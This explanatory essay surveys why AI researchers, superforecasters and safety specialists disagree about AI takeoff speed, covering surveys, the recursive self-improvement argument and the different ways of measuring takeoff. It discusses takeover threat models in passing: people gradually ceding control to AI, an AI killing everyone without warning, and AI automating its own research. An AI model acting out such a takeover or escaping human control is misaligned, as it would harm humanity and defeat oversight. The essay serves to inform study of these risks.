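# Why AI researchers, forecasters and safety specialists disagree about takeoff speed

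## Takeoff speed and the groups that disagree about it

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take days, months or perhaps a couple of years, while a slow one would take decades. Some people doubt that AI will ever far exceed human ability. Much of the interest in takeoff speed is about warning time. A regulator that needs three years to respond to a new technology could manage a slow takeoff, but a fast one would be over before it responded.

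Most published estimates come from AI researchers, who do technical work on AI; superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts; and safety specialists, who work to reduce harm from advanced AI. Safety specialists usually give the highest estimates of the danger from AI and superforecasters the lowest, while AI researchers' estimates vary widely.

### Timelines, takeoff and risk

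People who argue about the future of AI often treat three questions as one: when AI will reach human level (timelines), how fast it will improve from there (takeoff), and how likely the result is to do great harm (risk). That harm could be as severe as an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

A person can, without contradiction, hold any combination of views about when human-level AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve, and whether the outcome will be good. For example, a pessimistic engineer might expect human-level AI in 2028, followed by thirty years of gradual improvement during which people hand over one decision after another until they permanently lose control. An optimistic engineer might expect human-level AI no earlier than 2060, followed by a leap to superhuman ability within a month, and still expect a happy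 outcome because people will have learned by then how to give machines safe goals.

Participants in the debate also separate the question of how fast takeoff will be from the question of how well it will end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and one of the best-known defenders of fast takeoff, wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that a fast takeoff is not necessarily bad, because the outcome depends on the AI's goals. An online essay from the other side, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, says that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well but is not unambiguously safer, because the economy and society would already be in upheaval before the most dangerous systems arrived.

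Takeoff has two parts that can move at different speeds. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how quickly AI's abilities grow from how quickly its effect on the world grows. A laboratory might have a superhuman system for years before hospitals, factories and armies changed noticeably.

### The feedback loop and its brakes

The case for a fast takeoff rests mostly on the idea that AI could do AI research. Suppose a company trains a model that can do the job of a good research engineer. The company runs many copies day and night, and they find a better way to train models. The next model is more capable or needs less computing power, so the same computers can run better researchers or more of them, and they find the next improvement sooner. If each round takes less time than the one before, progress accelerates without further help from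 people, causing an intelligence explosion. If improvements become harder to find faster than the AI researchers' capacity grows, progress slows down.

The starting condition is AI R&D automation, in which AI does the research and engineering that produces better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. Older technologies also have feedback loops, since better chips run better chip-design software, but people still do most of the designing. In AI research, AI could take over nearly all of the work.

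Part of this is already happening. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. They judged that the productivity gains had not yet made the loop self-sustaining, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

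Limited computing power is the constraint on fast takeoff that people on both sides take most seriously. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article, Ege Erdil, co-founder of a startup that aims to automate software engineering, said that automating the research effort would not by itself drive enormous progress. Tom Davidson, who models takeoff at the nonprofit Forethought and takes the fast scenario seriously, called limited computing power the strongest objection to it. The strength of that objection depends heavily on whether a trial on a small model shows what will work on a huge one. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, Chan and colleagues write, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion. If small trials are enough, the constraint is much weaker.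 Extra chips would not ease it quickly, because a chip factory takes three to five years to build.

Waiting for training runs could also slow AI research. A large run can last three months or more, and a million AI researchers would have to wait for it just as a thousand human ones do. They might instead keep improving a model after its initial training, though nobody knows how much progress that would bring. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. At a July 2025 workshop of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, several participants had one of two scenarios in mind. In one, a few jobs that AI cannot do limit overall progress, however fast everything else becomes. In the other, progress may be very rapid, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) also describes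 two simpler scenarios, an explosion and a "fizzle" in which AI does more and more of the research but its abilities level off.

Slow adoption delays AI's effect on the world but not necessarily the technology itself. An AI that excels at AI research may know little about running a factory or a clinical trial. Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement here to whether such a system could learn a new field from little data, and whether that field requires a long process of real-world trial and error. If both plentiful data and many trials are needed, large effects outside AI companies will lag behind automation inside them, and governments could use that time.

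The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on guidance from over a hundred experts, treated a slowdown, continued progress at current rates and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030.

### Where the argument came from

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described the self-improvement loop in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but it was about timelines, so its failure doesn't refute his argument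 about takeoff.

The modern debate began in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about takeoff speed in blog posts over several weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects those posts and the transcript of a live 2011 debate. Yudkowsky imagined a small team that finds some deep insight, builds an AI able to reprogram itself, and watches it outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario known as "a brain in a box in a basement". In reply, Hanson argued from economic history that world growth had jumped sharply only with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that the first farmers and industrialists had gained only a modest lead because others copied them and traded with them.

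Hanson's favorite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. The team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to rewrite its own thinking process would depart from all such precedents.

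Hanson and Yudkowsky had trouble pinning down what they disagreed about. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI might go from unimportant to world-conquering in roughly a week. Yudkowsky answered that some years of work might come first, and that the argument would work just as well with a two-year takeoff. The motion for the 2011 debate was about whether the first movers would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had, with no mention of how long a takeoff would last. Hanson thought the basement scenario unlikely but was glad that somebody was working on it.

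In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued for a gradual takeoff. He reasoned that a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of very powerful AI would still have an enormous effect. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world, including the economy, before the most powerful ones exist. Christiano turned this prediction into a numerical test of economic growth. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to the pattern. He thought the best opposing argument was the gulf between chimpanzees and humans, where a modest biological change seems to have made a vast practical difference. But he considered the comparison weak because evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science, whereas engineers will be trying to make every intermediate AI useful.

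A gradual takeoff, in this sense, can still be fast. One section of Christiano's essay is headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because big changes start earlier if weak AI can cause them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 essay about a model in the same spirit, reports a forecast of about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Yudkowsky was not persuaded by Christiano's essay and went through it point by point in a 2021 exchange. The transcript ends with the two of them continuing the argument. Both are safety specialists, so an average of that group's views would hide a dispute that has run within it for years.

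### The groups

AI researchers learn to build systems and test them by experiment. Their training doesn't include forecasting, least of all forecasting how institutions will react. University researchers build their careers on publications and grants. Those at companies earn salaries and often shares, whose value depends on continued progress.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. They interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, most of them academics or current or former staff of leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through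 papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal recommendation. The interviews can show that academics and company researchers disagree, but give little indication of how large the division is across the profession.

Superforecasters got their name from forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues entered from 2011, with funding from the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a given leader would still hold office on a given date, and roughly the top 2% each year were named superforecasters. Whatever the subject, they look up how often similar things have happened, adjust for the case at hand, and update in small steps as news comes in. They are rewarded for accurate forecasts, which can be scored only once a question resolves. Most tournament questions resolved within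 about a year, so a good record on them is only indirect evidence of skill at questions about 2050, or about events with no close precedent.

Safety specialists work on the same subject but have varied training. Some are machine-learning engineers, and others are philosophers, economists or lawyers. They work in nonprofits, universities, government institutes and the safety teams of AI companies, and philanthropic donors fund much of the field. Colleagues respect them for spotting a danger early or finding a way to reduce it, and a specialist who came to think the danger was negligible would have some reason to change jobs. Safety specialists have usually spent far longer studying takeoff than anyone else.

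The groups overlap. Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, as well as the chief scientist of OpenAI, a co-founder of Anthropic, an Oxford philosopher and several full-time safety specialists. Jared Leibowich, a superforecaster, has led interviews with AI researchers about automating their own work, and told Transformer that the most frightening prospect of all was that the companies might succeed at it. Anyone who compares the groups has to decide where to place such people.

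### What might explain the gap

The disagreement may be partly about what "fast" means. If one person takes it to mean a week and another two years, as happened in 2008, they can argue even if they expect the same thing to happen. If so, the gap should narrow once everyone answers the same question, with the same start and end points and a stated number of years. If the gap stays as wide, it has some other cause.

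The groups may also disagree because some people know more than others. Superforecasters may not follow machine learning, and academics do not see the models that companies use internally before release. If this explains the disagreement, estimates should converge as people learn. Superforecasters who study AI should move toward the specialists, and academics should move closer to company staff as companies disclose more. The best-informed members of every group should also already be near agreement, but the long disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano counts against this.

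The choice of precedent could affect a forecast of takeoff speed more than the facts about AI do. A forecaster's reference class is the set of past cases that supplies a starting probability, and someone who starts from the Industrial Revolution will reach a different answer from someone who starts from the first human minds. If so, more technical knowledge would do little to settle the disagreement. Agreement on which cases count should help, as should an event that one picture of progress allows and the other rules out. Such events may be scarce. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau could each explain away contrary evidence. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected a plateau saw a limit on its intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress blamed poor software that somebody would soon fix.

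The remaining explanations are motive and selection. If salaries, status or loyalty distort people's estimates, then anonymity and rewards for accuracy should narrow the gap, and people who change employers should move toward the views of their new colleagues. Selection could produce a gap without any such distortion, if people who already fear AI go into safety work and others go elsewhere. In that case, evidence and better incentives need not shrink the gap, but people who held the same beliefs at the start of their careers should differ little later on, whichever profession they chose. Selection is easy to mistake for knowledge, because both would make the people who have studied AI risk longest the most worried about it. Telling them apart requires having people who did not choose the subject study it, then checking whether their estimates change.

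## What each group estimates

Polls of computer scientists about machine intelligence date back to at least the early 1970s. Most surveys since then have covered when it would arrive, and only a few have covered takeoff. The largest of those few sampled AI researchers, while superforecasters' estimates come from a handful of recent projects. None of the main surveys sampled safety specialists as a profession, so evidence of their views has to come from groups that include many of them.

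### From human level to far beyond it

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a system able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked each group to assume that HLMI would exist one day, and to estimate the probability that within two years of that day, and within thirty, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". They also asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied.

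The four groups differed widely. People at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly did technical work, and wanted the field to return to building machines with general abilities. Few of those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI did technical work, and many distrusted claims of easy progress. The other groups were a Greek professional association that accepts only published AI researchers, and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field.

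| Group | Replies | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 8% |

Every group thought a two-year takeoff unlikely, but they disagreed about whether thirty years would be enough. The median AGI participant was nearly sure it would be, while the median respondent among the most-cited authors gave it even odds. Müller and Bostrom asked about only these two periods, so their results don't distinguish people who expected a five-year takeoff from people who expected a twenty-five-year one.

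Across all replies, the median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. Those figures depend heavily on who answered. AGI participants were a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who replied. If every group had responded at the same rate, the Greek association would have supplied nearly half the answers, and the thirty-year figure would almost certainly have been lower.

The means in the catastrophe column can also mislead because a few respondents can pull a mean up a long way. If three of the 29 most-cited authors had answered 75% and the rest zero, their mean would still have been 8%. Müller and Bostrom described the split in that column as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also reported that the AGI participants were overwhelmingly technical. The members of both more worried groups had chosen to attend a conference on the larger questions about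 AI, so selection may explain part of the difference.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since put similar questions to many more AI researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, which drew 2,778 replies, or 15% of the people contacted. All the respondents had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. The survey's definition of HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, because it requires unaided machines to be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines that meet this definition would already be somewhat beyond human level when the takeoff period being estimated begins.

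Even so, the answers were much the same. In all three rounds the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI. The median chance of this within thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in the later rounds. On a separate question, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that worldwide technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Respondents thus considered dramatically faster progress more likely than vastly superhuman AI by either date, which is coherent if large numbers of merely human-level machines would be enough to speed up research.

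Grace and colleagues also summarized the main argument for a fast takeoff, the intelligence explosion argument, and asked AI researchers how likely it was to be broadly correct. In that summary, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median answer in each round was the middle band, 41–60%.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the date by which researchers collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, but the takeoff medians didn't change. Respondents apparently took the year's news as evidence about when human-level AI would arrive, but not about what would happen afterward. The unchanged medians may be weak evidence that opinion held steady, though, because fewer than 300 people answered each takeoff question in 2023 and people tend to give round numbers. A median can stay at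 10% while opinion shifts on either side of it.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace. METR measured progress in effective compute, the computing power that older methods would need to match a newer model. If a developer doubles its computing power and finds methods that need half as much, effective compute rises fourfold.

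The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. The two groups disagreed much more about its consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use in a single year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when METR told both groups to assume that progress had tripled, or even risen tenfold. Eighteen participants are too few to represent either group, and METR presents the study as a pilot. But if larger samples show the same pattern, much of the disagreement over takeoff is about how a fast takeoff would affect the world.

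### The chance of disaster

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was also 5% when the question covered only the next hundred years. It was 10% when the question named humans' inability to control AI as the cause, even though that is a narrower event, which shows how much wording can matter. The means were higher, from 14% to 19%, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

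The best-known comparison of specialists with superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast dozens of short-run events as well as the risk of global disaster from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an early online summary, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute later gave 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Many of the experts specialized in subjects other than AI.

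Participants first forecast alone, then debated in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The organizers wanted to reward accuracy but could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. So the organizers offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' forecasts accurately. This rewards people for knowing what their peers think, which makes forecasts more accurate only if the peers are roughly right.

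The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median estimates for extinction from any cause were 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. Participants argued for four months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups have been about equally accurate on the short-run questions that have since resolved.

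In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) single out AI as the long-run threat on which specialists were especially pessimistic. Experts and superforecasters did differ most on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was similar for nuclear war. The AI experts' figure for extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by nuclear war, specialists gave 0.55% and superforecasters 0.074%, a ratio of more than seven. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a broader disagreement about how likely the world is to end from any cause.

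Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. In a related survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute found that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages and saw examples of rare events to guide them. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because experts mostly arrived with settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. But nobody had tested this on the participants themselves, and even an effect a thousandth as large would change estimates by a factor of 1,000, while the gap between 3% and 0.38% is roughly a factor of eight.

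### The newest surveys

The tournament was a single event, but in the summer of 2025 the institute began a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), that questions the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced it, describes its aim as recording what experts and the public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and why. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts and 58 superforecasters who answered one early survey. The experts were 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

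The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between the experts and superforecasters on this panel, despite the gap usually seen between such groups. Where they did differ, experts tended to expect more progress. It also reports no systematic differences between the four professions.

By the spring of 2026 the superforecasters had, if anything, come to expect earlier dates than the experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups about an AI system that beats a highly skilled professional at nearly all of the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected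 it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the date by which the experts give even odds falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

The same survey repeated a question from 2025 about AI's importance in 2040, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them halved in about nine months because superforecasters raised their estimates more than experts did.

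LEAP's question format has also caused confusion. In the first wave, the experts' answers averaged 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and 28% for "slow", and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported these as probabilities. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that panelists had predicted what share of the panel would vote for each outcome after 2030. Someone certain of moderate progress would still answer 20% for "rapid" if they expected a fifth of the panel to vote for it. The institute then corrected its description.

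The LEAP results most useful for understanding takeoff come from May and June 2026, when panelists estimated risk under different speeds of progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe, again defined as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The estimates were 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and 0.08% and 1% for the period to 2030. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on that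 scale.

The next wave covered the possible benefits of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year jump in life expectancy among them. Forecasters can therefore rate the danger as high and still hope for large benefits.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people in AI companies or AI policy, and 38 superforecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts finished it, compared with 70% of the superforecasters. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and can finish years of research in months or days. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14%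 chance and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if the rapid scenario came true, compared with 2.4% in recent years. Superforecasters expected 4.0% and AI experts 5.3%. Many economists reasoned from electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came more from beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy than from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. METR's far smaller pilot, with different experts, suggested the same.

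### Who counts as an expert

LEAP seems to show experts and superforecasters in near agreement, while the tournament and METR's pilot show them far apart. Superforecasters have changed their forecasts, but the three projects also define "expert" differently. METR chose people with technical experience in AI or experience forecasting its progress, and only one of its eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. More than half of LEAP's experts in the wave described above were economists or think-tank staff. In the tournament, 42% of experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A finding that experts fear AI more than superforecasters do in one of these samples may therefore not hold in another.

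Estimates of harm are even harder to line up, because each survey counts a different event.

| Source | When people answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Existential catastrophe, given HLMI; no deadline | 18% (mean of all replies) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% AI experts; 0.38% superforecasters |
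| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment; no deadline | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |

A study that the University of Queensland (2026) announced in June gives figures that look far more alarming, but it uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe than LEAP does. International experts judged that, if nobody acts to reduce the danger, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk are each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years. The study counts a result as catastrophic if it involves at least a million deaths (roughly one eight-hundredth of the LEAP threshold), $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

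LEAP used a similar financial threshold when it asked its panelists how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, slightly higher than the median expert's 62%. Both groups put a quarter of that chance before 2031, or about 15% for the experts, so a five-year risk above 10% does not look extreme for a disaster of this size.

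A median can also hide disagreement within a group. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, yet 38% of researchers gave at least 10%, and one in ten gave at least 25%. Computer scientists were also divided in the early 1970s, when the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 of them. Of those who answered a question about an eventual machine takeover, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

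Differences within a profession can be larger than differences between professions. In the economic study, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of slow progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%, while the averages for economists and superforecasters were only six points apart, at 38.6% and 45%. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about advanced AI. They write that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

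Finally, published estimates are often older than they look. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's leading systems. The tournament's forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, but the journal article reporting them is from 2025. AI Impacts collected its survey answers in autumn 2023, and they too were published in a journal in 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described that survey as the most recent large one of its kind.

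A survey's forecasts can be out of date by the time they are published. Late in 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

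## Whether the groups mean the same thing by fast takeoff

Two people can both predict a "slow takeoff" and expect very different futures. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in 2014 for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. He called a takeoff of months or years "moderate" and one of minutes to days "fast". In 2018 Paul Christiano called his own forecast slow, although it allowed for a world transformed within a few years. On Bostrom's scale that is a moderate takeoff, and so is the two-year takeoff that Yudkowsky said would serve his case for a fast one.

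### Four measures

The most common measure of takeoff speed is the time AI takes to get from one level of ability to a higher one. Bostrom measures from human level to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. He forecasts about three years between the two, which would require effective compute to grow more than twentyfold a year.

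The length of a takeoff depends on where the clock starts. Suppose two people agree about every event between now and 2034, when AI becomes vastly superhuman. One starts the clock in 2027, with AI that can hold down an office job, and forecasts a seven-year takeoff. The other starts it in 2033, with AI that can do all of science, and forecasts a one-year takeoff. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests that this happens in practice. Cotra writes that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind, which makes the takeoff they forecast look longer.

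A second measure is a multiplier on the rate of AI progress, such as the threefold acceleration that METR asked about. It converts easily into time. If getting from human level to far beyond it would take thirty years at today's pace, it would take ten years at three times that pace, three years at ten times and less than four months at a hundred times. Choosing a unit of progress is harder. Effective compute is one candidate, but nobody knows how much ability each doubling of it will add once AI passes human level.

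Economists are more comfortable with a third measure, the time world output takes to double. Using it doesn't require deciding what counts as intelligent, and statisticians already collect the figures. But it lags, because a new technology has to spread before it affects output.

The fourth is the date when AI outweighs humans in deciding what happens in the world. It is the closest of the four to what safety specialists fear, but no statistical office tracks it. It also depends on both when human-level AI arrives and how long takeoff lasts after that. In 2023, two groups with opposite views of AI risk gave 2045 and 2450 for roughly this event. Working out how fast a takeoff either group expected would also require its date for human-level AI. Someone who answers 2060 may expect human-level AI in 2058 and a two-year takeoff, or human-level AI in 2030 and a thirty-year takeoff.

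### Christiano's doubling test

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

If output grows at a steady rate and doubles every T years, its annual growth rate is 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Output doubles in | Annual growth |
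|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 5 years | 15% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World growth in recent decades has been around 3% a year, so even the four-year doubling would be extraordinary. The table also shows that some forecasts are closer than they sound. Growth of 15% a year doubles output in five years, so a forecast of 15% growth describes nearly the same economy as a forecast of a four-year doubling.

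A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can be brief. Suppose growth is 3% one year and then 6%, 12%, 24% and 48% in the next four. This takeoff counts as slow because output more than doubles over those four years, before it first doubles in a single year. Yet going from ordinary growth to the brink of annual doubling takes only about five years.

AI Impacts looked for past exceptions to the rule, meaning times when economic output doubled in some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution counts as a slow takeoff by this test. In one case, output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as four thousand years. The other case was several thousand years earlier, around the beginning of farming, where the records are sparse.

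Christiano and Bostrom also measure different periods. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano writes that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He thought his opponents pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. Bostrom measures only from the point when AI reaches human level. A forecaster who expects a long, turbulent approach to human level and then a leap to superintelligence within a week could therefore be in Christiano's slow camp and Bostrom's fast one.

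Yudkowsky objected that the output test doesn't describe his view. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he denied expecting growth to leap from 3% a year to 3,000%. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% until, without warning, an AI killed everyone within seconds. On this view, world output would never double in four years, let alone one, and economic data would show nothing unusual before such an abrupt takeoff.

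### One future, opposite verdicts

AI ability can also grow much faster than economic output in less drastic scenarios. Suppose that in January 2030 a company has an AI that equals the best people at every kind of mental work, and that by December its successor is far better than anyone. The new system designs excellent factories and medicines, but builders still have to construct the factories and regulators still require trials of the medicines. World economic growth stays near 3% a year until the end of 2034, runs at 20% from 2035 to 2038, and first reaches 100% in 2042. Governments and boards keep the important decisions for years, and hand over most of them to AI by 2050.

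| Measure | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Time between ability levels | Human level to far beyond it in 11 months | Fast |
| Multiplier on AI progress | About 30 years' worth in 2030 | Fast |
| Doubling time of world output | Four-year doubling by 2038, first one-year doubling in 2042 | Slow |
| Date AI outweighs humans | 2050, twenty years after human level | Slow |

An engineer at the company would remember 2030 as a year of explosive AI progress, but a finance minister would remember it as an ordinary year, five years before economic growth picked up. They could argue about takeoff speed while agreeing about everything that happened.

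The reverse can happen too. The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and everything else. If the AI part grows steadily from a tiny base, it hardly affects the total until shortly before it dominates. Suppose it starts at a quarter of one percent of output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows at 3%. Total output rises by about 76% over the first four years, which is short of a doubling, then more than doubles in the fifth. Christiano's test would call that a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate without a sudden breakthrough.

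### Every task and every occupation

The AI Impacts surveys contain the clearest evidence of how much wording can matter. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 AI researchers when they expected HLMI, their term for machines that outdo human workers at every task. They asked another 774 about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could outdo human workers in every occupation. Both definitions covered what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

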